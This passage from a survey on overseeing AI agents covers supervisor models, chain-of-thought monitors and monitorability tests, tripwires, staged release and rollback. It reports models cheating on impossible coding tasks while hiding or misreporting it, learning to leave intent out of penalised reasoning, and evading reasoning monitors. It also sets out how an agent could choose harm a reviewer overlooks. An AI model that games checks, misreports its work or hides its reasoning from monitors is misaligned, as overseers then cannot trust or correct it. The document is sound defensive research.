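| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 29.1 | 45.5 | 47.1 | 2 | 5,906 |
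| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 27.5 | 43.5 | Not tested | 3 | 8,660 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 21.7 | 35.5 | 32.3 | 1 | 1,732 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 19.7 | 32.9 | 37.1 | 8 | 1,766 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.1 | 30.6 | 45.2 | 3 | 1,008 |

All five supervisors did much more good than harm. Each intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs, so they differed more in choosing corrections that worked than in noticing problems. The top two performed too similarly to rank, and they wrote by far the most at each check, which may have helped.

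GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best models at correcting failures afterwards, with 45.2 points, but scored only 30.6 on the same runs when it had to prevent the failures. The 14.5-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance (*p* = 0.002). None of the other three models showed a reliable difference. Sol tended to intervene early, and in 81% of failing runs its correction made the agent read something, such as a policy or an order. The other supervisors did this less than half the time and more often corrected the faulty action itself. An agent can read the right document and still make the same mistake. The restriction to irreversible actions does not seem to explain the gap, because 90% of the corrections Sol made afterwards were also at points where a live supervisor could have acted. A company choosing a supervisor should therefore test it on live runs, not on how well it explains past failures.

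DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the best supervisors, even though it was also the agent that produced 41 of the 62 failures. For unintentional mistakes, a second look at the right moment may help more than a more powerful reviewer.

The false alarms did almost no damage, because the agent usually completed the task anyway. They would be more of a nuisance in ordinary work, where far fewer than 62 in 87 runs are heading for failure. If 5% of runs were failing, a supervisor with GPT-6 Luna's false-alarm rate of 32% would interrupt about six good runs for every bad one. Most of the good runs came from a stronger agent than the one behind the failing runs, so a supervisor might have been reacting to the agent's style rather than to errors. Canale and Soulis checked this with extra successful runs by the weaker agents and found no more false alarms on those than on the stronger agent's. The results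 come from one simulated office with small agents, and they do not show how well the same supervisors would do in a code repository.

### Honest mistakes and deliberate harm

A reviewer's average miss rate is weak evidence of how often it would miss harmful actions chosen to get past it. Suppose a reviewer misses 17% of harmful actions because it always overlooks one kind, such as deletions that resemble routine tidying, and catches all the others. An agent doesn't choose its honest mistakes to evade review, so about 17% of them will be of that kind. But an agent that was trying to cause damage and could predict what the reviewer overlooks could choose that kind every time, and the reviewer would miss all of its harmful actions.

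The corrections in *ReplayRCA* also work only because the agent is trying to do the task. Once it has the right policy or the right amount, it usually carries on correctly. An agent pursuing some other aim could try again later in the run. DeepSeek's success at supervising its own mistakes isn't reassuring here either, because a second copy of a model with harmful aims might share those aims.

Apollo's synthetic attacks come closer to deliberate harm, and auto mode caught most of them. But they were a fixed collection from a two-week project, and a determined agent could keep looking for an attack that was not among them. Trębacz and colleagues state that Auto-review does not protect against a model that strategically hides its intentions. Such a model could make a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

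Hiding the agent's explanations from the reviewer helps with one part of this problem, because a false justification then cannot influence the reviewer. But the reviewer also misses any reasoning that reveals a harmful purpose behind a routine-looking command. Anthropic regards reviewers that read the reasoning as a complement for that case.

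## Experiments on reading an AI's stated reasoning for harmful intent

A reasoning monitor is an automated reviewer that reads an AI agent's stated reasoning. It may catch an agent that deletes a branch to hide a mistake, even though the command is the same one used in an ordinary clean-up.

### How a reasoning monitor works

The monitor is usually a second language model. It receives the user's request and the agent's written reasoning. The version OpenAI normally uses also receives the agent's tool calls and their results. The monitor is given a question, such as whether the agent is trying to do something the user would object to, and answers with a score. If the score exceeds the developer's threshold, the surrounding program holds the agent's next action. A person can then examine the action, or the program can ask the agent to try again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain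 of Thought Monitorability*, point out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful when the agent can easily try again.

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to delete every server branch that nobody has touched for a year. The agent proposes to delete eleven branches, all old enough. One of them holds a test of the payment system, and the agent's reasoning includes "This test would show that my fix from last week doesn't work, so it's convenient that it goes with the rest." A reviewer that sees only actions would approve this as an authorised deletion of an old branch. So would the reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode, which never receives the agent's text. A monitor that reads the reasoning might score the action at 90 out of 100. With a threshold of 70, the program would hold the deletion until the user had looked at the test.

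Reasoning can also give an earlier warning than actions do. The agent might write at step 3 that it will remove the test once it has permission to delete branches, but not request the deletion until step 40. If a monitor catches that sentence when it is written, someone has 37 steps to intervene before any harm occurs.

A lower threshold catches more harmful plans but also interrupts more harmless work. Developers can set the threshold using runs known to be safe, as Lin and colleagues did for DreamGuard.

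### Why an aim might appear in writing

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argue that hard tasks force a model to write its reasoning down. Nearly all leading models are transformers, networks that produce text one token at a time. For each token, information passes through a fixed number of layers in one direction. A result from a late layer can reach an earlier one only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the input for the next token. A long enough chain of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text. The model uses this text as working memory, much as a person multiplying two six-digit numbers writes down the partial products.

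Models also tend to write down their intentions even when nothing forces them to. In earlier experiments, models that cheated or followed planted instructions often first wrote sentences such as "Let's hack" or "Let's sabotage". Developers usually reward a reasoning model for its final result, not its reasoning, so training gives it no direct incentive to make the reasoning look good.

The argument from working memory is stronger than the argument from habit, but it implies only that some of the reasoning behind a hard task will appear in the text. The harmful part could still be missing. The argument also gives little reason to expect written reasoning on easy tasks. An elaborate plan to copy data out of a company unnoticed may need pages of reasoning, but deleting a branch that holds an embarrassing test needs almost none. Korbak and colleagues consider it an open question whether the most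 serious harms require difficult reasoning.

They list four developments that could make reasoning harder to monitor:

- Much larger amounts of reinforcement learning could cause the text to drift away from readable language, because only the result earns a reward.
- Developers might train the reasoning directly, for example to make it shorter or less offensive, and it would then reflect the model's decisions less well.
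- Pressure could arrive indirectly. The same network writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to look good may affect both.
- New architectures could let models carry out long chains of reasoning internally, without writing anything.

Small models with the last of these features already exist. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) tests two such models, which pass information through the same layers several times before writing each token. When the models were told to conceal something or knew of a monitor, raising the number of passes from four to eight made their reasoning less revealing on questions about logic, science and engineering. Monitorability stayed fairly stable on the other five kinds of task. In models of this size, extra internal computation reduced monitorability but did not eliminate it.

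### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) presents 13 tests of how much a model's reasoning reveals, and Guan, Wang and colleagues give the details in *Monitoring Monitorability*. In each test, one model does a task and a monitor, normally GPT-5 Thinking, has to work out something about what the first model did. The tests fall into three types.

In an intervention test, researchers change one thing about a task and check whether the monitor can tell that the change affected the answer. For example, they add a hint to a multiple-choice question: "A professor at Stanford has indicated the answer is D." In a more realistic version, they add a patient's own guess to a medical case. The monitor reads runs with and without the hint, but the researchers tell it that the hint was there every time, so it cannot score well merely by noticing when the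 hint is missing.

A process test uses problems that people can solve in only a few known ways. One physics question asks for the speed of a muon, a short-lived particle, and experts identified three routes to the answer. If the model answers correctly, it almost certainly took one of these routes, and the monitor has to find evidence of which one.

In an outcome-property test, researchers can tell from the result whether the model did a certain thing. For example, they might set a programming task that nobody can complete honestly, so a model whose code passes the checks must have cheated. Before cheating, one model wrote that its trick was "arguably cheating", while another cheated and told the user it had implemented the fix.

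Guan and colleagues score the monitor by multiplying the share of real cases it detects by the share of other cases it correctly leaves alone. If *m* is its miss rate and *f* its false-alarm rate, then

score = (1 − *m*)(1 − *f*).

A monitor that guesses at random scores 0.25, and one that raises an alarm every time scores zero. Unlike overall accuracy, the score does not depend on how often a model misbehaves, so it is suitable for comparing models. For the same reason, it does not show what share of alarms will be correct. When harm is rare, most alarms can be false even from a monitor that scores 0.98.

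Intervention tests need adjusted scoring because nobody can tell which individual answers the hint caused. Suppose a model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it. The hint raised the rate by 60 points, so it must have caused at least 60 of every 85 matching answers, or about 71%. The monitor gets the maximum detection score if it flags at least 71% of the matching answers, and about half that score if it flags 35%.

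If an intervention, such as a hint, has little effect, chance can dominate the score. In an early version of the tests, one model's reasoning about deliberately giving wrong answers seemed to become less revealing late in training. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, later traced this to noise. The model had almost stopped giving wrong answers on purpose, so the monitor had little to detect. They now use some samples to decide whether an intervention had an effect and the rest to score the monitor.

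### How much the reasoning added in 2025

In almost every setting that OpenAI tested in 2025, a monitor that read only an agent's reasoning, without seeing what the agent did, performed substantially better than one that read only its actions and final answers. Monitors that read all three generally did best.

The exceptions fit the argument about working memory. In most of the outcome-property tests, Guan and colleagues found only misses that seemed to come from wrong labels. But they found real misses in a test with broken tools, where the model could falsely report that it had finished, which takes no planning. Monitorability was also very low in a test of whether models side with a user who describes a personal dispute.

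Longer reasoning was generally easier to monitor. OpenAI also got more text to monitor by asking the model a follow-up question afterward, such as whether it had used the hint. The new reasoning helped the monitor more than the model's answer did, because models revealed more in their reasoning than they told the user. A company could reserve these follow-up questions for cases where an action is irreversible or a first score falls close to the threshold.

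Reinforcement learning seemed to do little damage to monitorability at that time. OpenAI tracked two models, o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max, through training. Monitorability rose early in both and then stayed roughly level, apart from a considerable dip midway through GPT-5.1 Codex Max's training. It mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. OpenAI acknowledged that two training runs cannot rule out damage from much larger ones.

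The effect of model size is less direct. A larger model does more computation for each token, so it can do more of a task without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI trained a family of models with amounts of computation that varied about a hundredfold in pretraining, the initial stage of learning from large amounts of text. It found that a smaller model reasoning at length could often match a larger one reasoning briefly, while being easier to monitor. Using the smaller model takes more computation when it runs and loses a little capability, which OpenAI calls a monitorability tax. The amount of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained each size only once, and one size was well off the trend.

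All the monitors were OpenAI models, which may be better at interpreting reasoning from related models, so the relative scores of different companies' models are less reliable than the finding that access to reasoning helps monitors. Guan and colleagues also found a few cases in training where text in an agent's final response fooled a monitor. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations from the input to auto mode's reviewer because of this kind of risk. A developer might therefore benefit from running one monitor that reads the agent's text and another that doesn't.

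### Why rewarding clean reasoning can hide intent

If a monitor finds harmful intentions in a model's reasoning, developers may want to train the model not to have them. The obvious method is to lower the reward whenever such an intention appears. But the model can avoid the penalty either by giving up the intention or by keeping it but no longer writing it down.

Suppose a model faces an impossible programming task and earns 1 point if its code passes the checks, even by cheating. The developer subtracts 2 points if the model's stated reasoning mentions cheating. An honest failure earns 0, cheating after writing about it earns −1, and cheating without writing about it earns 1. Training strengthens the behaviour that earns the most points, which here is cheating without writing about it. The penalty would work as intended only if the model couldn't cheat without writing about it, or if the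 developer could also detect the cheating itself.

In March 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI showed that when a model was penalised for revealing its cheating, it learned to leave the intention out of its reasoning. It often carried on cheating, but the monitor reported less of it. Korbak and colleagues cite this work as a warning.

Guan and colleagues trained models of about the size of o4-mini in a similar way to check whether their tests would detect a loss of monitorability. They rewarded one model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. Its monitorability dropped sharply, at first because it wrote much less and later because it wrote single filler words such as "Weasel". They penalized another model for mentioning any of three topics, including cheating. It showed a small decline on only one of the 13 tests, probably because those topics seldom came up in training.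 The tests can therefore detect crude damage, but a narrow loss may show up in only one test or in none.

Users who see the reasoning and complain about it can also give the company a motive to make it look respectable. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), gives this as the main reason the company hid the reasoning of its first reasoning model, o1-preview. A secondary reason was to stop competitors from training their own models on it. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, similarly recommends that developers avoid training reasoning to "look nice" and declines to recommend publishing it. When the reasoning is hidden, users lose the chance to notice a misreading in it before it shapes a plan.

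*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) reports that a badly specified reward, one that reinforces something other than what the developer wanted, can also make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. This can happen even if nobody set out to train the reasoning.

### When companies graded reasoning by accident

Developers have also trained on reasoning by accident. During reinforcement learning, AI models called graders read a model's work and help set its reward. OpenAI discovered that some graders for its recent models had also been given the models' reasoning. It investigated the consequences and showed a draft of its analysis to Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Redwood's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* describes the evidence ("CoT" is chain of thought and "RL" is reinforcement learning).

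OpenAI found that giving graders access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores. Monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training, and GPT-5.4 Instant's monitorability score did not change when OpenAI repeated its training. In separate experiments, several properties of the text stayed the same across various amounts of training on reasoning.

Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that substantial damage was unlikely, and estimated that this evidence removed 80% of the concern the news would otherwise have raised. It also described a case that the evidence cannot rule out. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader handled 1.5% of the trajectories. If the model mentioned a desire for power in one in 1,000 of those, and the grader marked it down only then, 15 trajectories in every million would be affected. (The review gives a figure ten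 times as high, apparently because of a multiplication error.) An effect this small would not show up in comparisons of average scores, but it might be enough training for the model to learn to stop mentioning the desire.

Redwood Research put the chance of something like this at about 3%. Even then, a monitor would probably catch the model planning a particular harmful action. The greater harm would be that the developer would miss evidence of the model's bad aims and might pass them on to later models trained on its output.

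Anthropic has made the same mistake more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that an error exposed about 8% of the reasoning to the reward function and affected three models, Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Several teams and programs handle the same text during training, so a company with a policy of not grading reasoning also needs software that checks whether the policy holds. OpenAI found its own errors after building such software.

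### Models that can control what they write

A monitor is less trustworthy if a model can choose what its reasoning shows. In 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported a test of this ability with more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined an ordinary question with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lowercase or avoid a certain word. Among the 13 models tested, the lowest compliance rate was 0.1%, and no frontier model at the time exceeded 15.4%. The Decoder reported that an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 36.1%, and that the models followed such instructions in their final answers 37.8% to 69.3% of the time.

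Larger models had somewhat more control over their stated reasoning, while longer reasoning and more reinforcement learning reduced it. In one small model trained on mathematics, the score fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised their control only slightly. OpenAI concluded that this ability was unlikely to pose a major risk to monitoring at the time, but planned to keep measuring it.

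Six months later the picture had changed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published in September with the release of that model, compares three generations on reasoning of similar length, between 750 and 1,250 tokens:

| Model | Share of reasoning that followed the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 16.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% |

Astra's control over its written reasoning also grew during reinforcement learning, whereas training had reduced it in the earlier study. OpenAI is still investigating why. It is fairly confident that direct grading of the reasoning was not a significant cause, and quite confident that changes in architecture do not explain the difference. As this control grew, so did Astra's ability to do tasks without written reasoning. A model that does not need its reasoning for a task can write anything there. In one case, OpenAI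 told Astra to think about anything except a trivia question. Astra described sunlight on a wooden desk in its reasoning, then answered the question correctly.

A model's ability to follow instructions about the style of its reasoning is only loosely connected to its ability to hide a harmful plan. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared this control over reasoning with monitorability across 12 models and found that the relationship depended on the kind of instruction and the kind of test. Control is better treated as an early warning that a monitor may miss harmful plans than as a measure of how many it will miss.

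### Monitorability in late 2026

OpenAI also measured Astra's monitorability directly and found it substantially lower than that of earlier models. Most of the decline came from shorter reasoning, which often left out the evidence a monitor needs and was sometimes empty. When OpenAI compared longer pieces of reasoning of equal length, the gap between Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol mostly disappeared. It remained in two tests, one of them about destructive actions, where Astra gave reasons that seemed independent of what had influenced it. In impossible programming tasks, Astra often described a way around the rules as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly called it a bypass.

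A monitor that read only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, but not always for reassuring reasons. In one test, both models leaked the same confidential figures, but Astra hid them less well. A monitor that read everything generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model sometimes succeeded, but a sensitive monitor that read both its reasoning and its actions caught nearly every sabotage attempt. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi's commentary on the next version's system card, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at evading reasoning monitors in some tests.

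OpenAI found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside unrelated text, and infers that the danger may be largely limited to harmful tasks that need little reasoning. But evaluations by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task Astra can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold. As that length grows, the argument that a model needs written reasoning as working memory applies to fewer tasks.

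Lower monitorability also makes a low count of flagged misbehaviour harder to interpret. OpenAI had Astra and Sol continue 54,218 past coding tasks from inside the company, and its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of Sol's. The true rates could be equal if the monitor was less than half as likely to catch Astra's misbehaviour as Sol's. That seems unlikely for the kinds of actions flagged here, such as deleting stored data without permission, because they are visible without the reasoning. It is a greater concern for subtler misbehaviour, such as deliberately doing safety research badly, which looks like an honest failure unless the reasoning reveals the intent.

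Pachocki, who co-wrote the more encouraging 2025 study, wrote in a September 2026 essay that OpenAI's ability to rely on reasoning monitors is "progressively diminishing", for three reasons. First, agents now mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AIs and tools, and developers have to supervise many of those messages. Second, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning. Third, they can do more without writing any reasoning. Pachocki considers these problems solvable but expects confidence in monitoring to increasingly constrain AI progress.

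### Incomplete reasoning can still reveal harm

Arguments against relying on stated reasoning predate these measurements. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to multiple-choice questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it. Korbak and colleagues cite this study as evidence that stated reasoning is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. Researchers call stated reasoning faithful if it reflects the model's actual reasoning.

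An AI's stated reasoning doesn't have to be fully faithful for monitoring to work. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4. A reader who knows that fact can still follow the working. Similarly, an agent planning to delete old branches might leave out how it identified them but write that one contains the only copy of a colleague's work. The omission would make the reasoning unfaithful, but a monitor could still stop the deletion.

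*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) argues that evidence of faithfulness cannot substitute for evidence of monitorability, or the reverse. A monitor cannot use faithful reasoning written in a language it cannot read, and a model could describe its calculations faithfully while omitting the one fact that mattered for safety.

How much an omission matters depends on whether a developer relies on the monitor's alarms or on the absence of alarms. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless actions. The table shows the chance that an action is harmful after the monitor has read the reasoning.

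| Harmful actions that the monitor detects | Chance of harm after an alarm | Chance of harm after no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7.4% | 0.02% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 0.08% |

An alarm from even the weaker monitor raises the estimated probability of harm about twentyfold. With the $50,000 of irreversible harm from the earlier cost example, the expected loss from letting the action through rises from $50 to about $980, so holding it for a person to review is clearly worthwhile. If the weaker monitor raises no alarm, the expected loss falls only to about $40, and the developer has learned almost nothing. Incomplete reasoning can therefore be very useful for stopping particular actions even though it provides almost no evidence that an agent is safe.

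These numbers are calculated as if omissions occurred at random. An average detection rate is weak evidence about a model that deliberately hides its worst intentions, whether the reviewer is reading its reasoning or its actions.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) found that monitoring also failed on tasks too difficult for models to do without written reasoning. This weakens the strongest part of Korbak and colleagues' argument, though they had already warned that the harmful part of the reasoning might be the part that stays hidden. Nobody has yet explained the failures, and the experiments used harmless behaviours as stand-ins for dangerous ones and models with at most 31 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

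*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes that developers publish an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring depends on. The conditions form a chain, so the earliest one to fail shows where monitoring first went wrong. A single score would be less informative, because Astra's shorter reasoning and its misleading justifications both lower it, but a developer would have to fix them in different ways.

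### Reading a plan from internal activations

A monitor could in principle examine the model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it runs, instead of its written reasoning, because a model that plans without writing the plan down still has to compute it. For example, developers could train a detector on activations from known cases of deception and have it flag similar patterns.

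Monitoring a model's internals is much less mature than reading its written reasoning. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum judged that methods for interpreting internals could not yet provide comparable insight, so it recommended that developers, other things being equal, prefer architectures that need written reasoning until those methods catch up. In September, OpenAI listed activation monitoring among the alternatives it was investigating for Astra's successors. Pachocki hopes to combine it with reasoning monitors by training monitors that can directly access the network's internals.

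A detector of this kind might show that a model is deceiving someone but not what it intends to do. That would justify a pause at an approval gate, but the user would still not know which branch to save. Researchers would also need to test the detector on cases where they know the answer, and such cases are difficult to build when the plan never appears in words. OpenAI's intervention and outcome-property tests could help, because they establish what influenced a model or what it did without relying on its reasoning. Guan and colleagues designed them so that researchers can give the monitor activations instead of text and compare the scores.

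## Engineering tests of tripwires, staged execution and rollback

When a reviewer lets a harmful action through, the surrounding program can still limit the damage by halting the agent under a fixed rule, releasing its work in stages or undoing its actions. Engineers can test these mechanisms more directly than a reviewer's judgement, because they can check whether a command ran or a file was restored.

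### Tripwires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tripwires in *Superintelligence* (2014), a book about AI systems far more capable than people. John Danaher's summary for the IEET, a technology think tank, lists three types. A behavioural tripwire detects an attempt to break out of confinement, such as a radio signal from an isolated computer. An ability tripwire shuts the project down if regular tests find a new skill or unusually fast improvement. A content tripwire monitors the system's internal processing for signs such as changes in how it represents its goals. *Superintelligence 13*, the notes of an online reading group, also mentions "honey pots", which tempt a badly behaved system into an action that gives it away.

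Present-day agents mostly have behavioural tripwires. The table shows four that a developer might set in the branch example.

| Tripwire | Condition that halts the agent | Harm it would not stop |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden class of action | Any deletion on the server | Overwriting a branch with an older version |
| Decoy credential | Any use of a fake administrator password | A deletion with the agent's own valid password |
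| Deletion limit | More than five branches in one task | Deleting the one branch that matters |
| Limit on denials | Three blocked actions in a row | A harmful action that the reviewer approves |

A tripwire is reliable for the condition it is set for because checking that condition takes no judgement, so the result doesn't depend on how tired anyone is or how convincing the agent's explanation sounds. In *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents*, Boyang Yan (2025) tested a program that blocks a list of forbidden commands, such as one that reformats a disk. It blocked all 20 attempts to run them. Every command tested was on the list, so the test shows that the matching works but not that the list is complete.

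*Agent Recovery Gone Wrong* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) measured how much harm a narrow condition can miss. In a simulated set of everyday apps, such as shopping and payments, agents whose code failed halfway often rewrote it and ran it again, and sometimes ordered the same product twice. A rule that flagged repeated calls caught 75% of the duplicated actions, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But it caught only 41% of all the harm, because most of the rest came from deletions and new mistakes, which don't involve repeated calls.

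Developers can make a tripwire catch more by basing its condition on a command's effects. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong et al., 2026) describes a program that runs each command on a private copy of the user's files and then inspects the changes. In one test, a routine-looking helper command altered a file that controls remote logins, which was clear from the changed file but not from the request. In another, a clean-up command stayed inside a folder where the agent was free to work, so an ordinary sandbox would have allowed it. Cordon discarded the deletions because their total across the whole task exceeded its limit.

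The condition can also depend on what the agent did earlier. Waghmare and Sufi tested a rule that, once an agent has read any data, holds every later action that could send data out, unless the developer has approved the destination. They applied it to recorded runs, including 29 successful attacks in which they could identify the harmful action. The rule would have held that action in all 29, while a simpler rule that holds every action that changes something would have held it in 18. The first rule caught the other 11 because it treats visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out. In 1,209 harmless runs, it would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule, but both rules interrupt often enough to cause approval fatigue.

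Claude Code's limit on denials is three in a row or twenty in a session. At the 0.4% false-block rate from Anthropic's March test, an agent doing only harmless work would reach twenty blocks after about 5,000 reviewed actions on average. If false blocks were independent, the chance of any given three harmless actions in a row all being blocked would be about 1 in 16 million. In practice, a blocked agent tends to try something similar next. Boyang Yan reports that small models sometimes kept retrying a forbidden command. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest that the agent is persisting with something it shouldn't do, or that the reviewer keeps misunderstanding a legitimate task, and a person can help in either case.

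A decoy credential, or honeytoken, is a fake password or key that no legitimate task needs. Companies plant them to catch intruders. *PHANTOM* (2026) explains that a decoy can raise an alarm when someone tries to use it, even if nobody noticed the theft. It also warns that decoys made from a template are easy to recognise, because real credentials carry details of the organisation that uses them. The paper is about human attackers and their scanning tools. For an AI agent, the alarm should go off only when the agent tries to log in with the decoy, because an agent asked to search a repository for exposed passwords would open the decoy as part of its job.

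Bostrom worried that an advanced AI might subvert a tripwire in an unforeseen way, and that developers might grow impatient with repeated shutdowns and undermine the tripwire themselves.

Retraining an agent until it no longer triggers a tripwire can also teach it to do harm that the tripwire doesn't detect. Suppose that 10 of 100 versions of an agent are harmful and the tripwire detects eight of them. If the developers discard those eight, two of the remaining 92 are harmful. If they instead retrain the eight until they pass, four might learn to behave well and four might learn to do similar harm without meeting the tripwire's condition. Six of the 100 versions would then be harmful, and the tripwire would detect none of them. These numbers are invented, but in OpenAI's experiment a model that lost reward for writing about cheating did learn to cheat without writing about it. The risk is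 smaller if the condition is the harm itself, such as lost customer data, than if it is only a sign of harm. Developers can also keep some tripwires out of training and use them only to test the finished agent.

### Releasing work in stages

Staged execution doesn't require anyone to describe a harm in advance, but someone has to notice it when it appears. Suppose a company asks an agent to email a discount code to 5,000 customers, but the code doesn't work.

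| Stage | What happens | Problem that it could reveal | Emails sent so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry run | The program lists the recipients and sends nothing | The wrong customers | 0 |
| Draft | An employee reads a finished email | The wrong discount | 0 |
| Small first batch | The program sends 50 emails | A code that fails at the checkout | 50 |
| Holding period | The program waits for complaints and failed orders | The same problem, if customers are slow to use the code | 50 |
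| Full release | The program sends the rest | Whatever the earlier stages missed | 5,000 |

Some cloud services, such as Amazon's AWS, already offer dry runs. *GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) recommends that more services do so, because a preview lets the user approve the result of an agent's action before it becomes final. In this example, neither the dry run nor the draft would reveal the fault, because it appears only when a customer tries the code.

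Let *N* be the total number of emails, *n* the number in the first batch and *q* the probability that the company notices the fault before it releases the rest. The expected number of faulty emails is

*n* + (1 − *q*)(*N* − *n*).

With a first batch of 50 and an 80% chance of noticing the fault, the company sends 50 + 0.2 × 4,950 = 1,040 faulty emails on average, compared with 5,000 if the agent sends everything at once. In any single case, it has an 80% chance of sending only 50 and a 20% chance of sending all 5,000.

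The chance of noticing matters much more than the size of the batch. A first batch of 10 would lower the expected number only to 1,008, while raising the chance of noticing to 95% would lower it to about 298. The holding period is valuable because it gives the company time to notice. If the company waits just an hour and has only a 40% chance of noticing by then, the expected number rises to 3,020.

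Adding a second batch of 500 would reduce the expected number from 1,040 to 328 if the company had another, independent 80% chance of noticing a fault it had missed the first time. But if the company missed the fault because nobody monitors failed orders, it will miss it again, and the second batch won't reduce the expected number.

Small batches are also less likely to reveal a fault that affects few people. If 1% of the emails are faulty, a random batch of 50 has about a 40% chance of containing at least one of them, and the company would need a batch of about 300 to reach 95%. It could improve the odds by choosing the 50 to include customers from every country and with every type of account.

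Staging can't contain harm that a single action can cause. If the agent attaches the full customer list to each email, the first 50 recipients already have it.

### Methods of rollback

The simplest way to prepare for rollback is to take a snapshot, a copy of the current state. Boyang Yan's program copies the project folder before any command that might change it, and restores the copy if the command reports an error. It restored the folder in all 20 tests with failed commands. For a project of 250 megabytes, this added 1.82 seconds to a software installation that otherwise took 4.69 seconds. (Yan gives the overhead as 14.5%, but these timings imply 39%.) A command that deletes the wrong folder usually reports success, so the program discards the snapshot the user needs. A safer program would keep the snapshot until someone had checked the result.

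Another method is to keep a log that pairs each action with its inverse. Patil and colleagues' GoEX, an early program for running agents' actions, lets developers supply these pairs. If they don't, a language model proposes the inverse. For databases and files, GoEX can then try both actions on a miniature database or a copy of the folder to see whether the second reverses the first. To undo sending a Slack message, for example, the inverse must delete that message and no others. Some databases can also keep changes provisional until the user accepts them. This guarantees a clean undo, but it can make other users wait.

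*POLAR* (2026) describes a related system, STRATUS, which repairs faults in cloud services. STRATUS records its actions on a stack. After each attempted repair, it measures how severe the fault is and uses the result to decide whether to keep or reverse the repair. Unlike Boyang Yan's program, it can therefore reverse a command that ran without an error but made the fault worse.

Compensating actions, such as refunds for mistaken charges, have to run in the right order because later actions often depend on earlier ones. *SagaLLM* (2025) uses a record of these dependencies to order the compensating actions, and saves the original inputs to match each compensating action to the one it reverses. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) argues that SagaLLM still relies on a language model to fill in the details. A mistake by the model could refund the wrong amount or the wrong customer.

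### What rollback cannot restore

Rollback cannot reverse a disclosure, and it may come too late because people have already reacted to the agent's mistake. If an agent cancels a customer's order by mistake, the company can reinstate it an hour later, but the customer may already have bought the product elsewhere and would then have two. *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026) therefore treats recovery as a choice among several acceptable outcomes. The fastest repair may be less complete than a slower one, or cause new harm. In this case, the customer would probably rather decide whether to reinstate the order than have the company do it automatically.

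Rollback can also destroy later work. Waghmare and Sufi had an agent edit a file, made a second edit on behalf of someone else, and then tried to undo the agent's edit. Restoring a snapshot erased the second edit in all eight tests. A more selective method removed only the agent's edit in the four tests where the two edits were in separate paragraphs. In the other four, where both edits were on the same line, it left the file unchanged for a person to fix.

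A similar problem arose in Git when Waghmare and Sufi used a standard method to undo the latest commit (a saved set of changes) after a colleague had added a commit on top of the agent's. This removed the colleague's commit from the branch and kept the agent's. In a database test, removing a table the agent had created also removed a row that someone had since added to it. The database then matched its starting state, so a test that checked only for that match would have passed. Canale and Soulis could safely return their simulated office to an earlier moment, but doing so in a shared workplace could erase changes other people had made since.

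Rollback is even harder when several agents work at once. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) points out that when agents' actions are interleaved, undoing one agent's work may require coordinating with the others.

### When agents do their own repairs

Without a rollback system, an agent has to undo its own changes, and agents have been poor at this. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) tested how well agents that operate a computer through its screen could return the computer to an earlier state. Even the strongest agents, based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, had limited success, and the best open model succeeded less than 1% of the time on average. Explicit recovery strategies helped the general-purpose models most, which suggests that these models have some of the necessary skill but don't use it unprompted. Newer models may do better.

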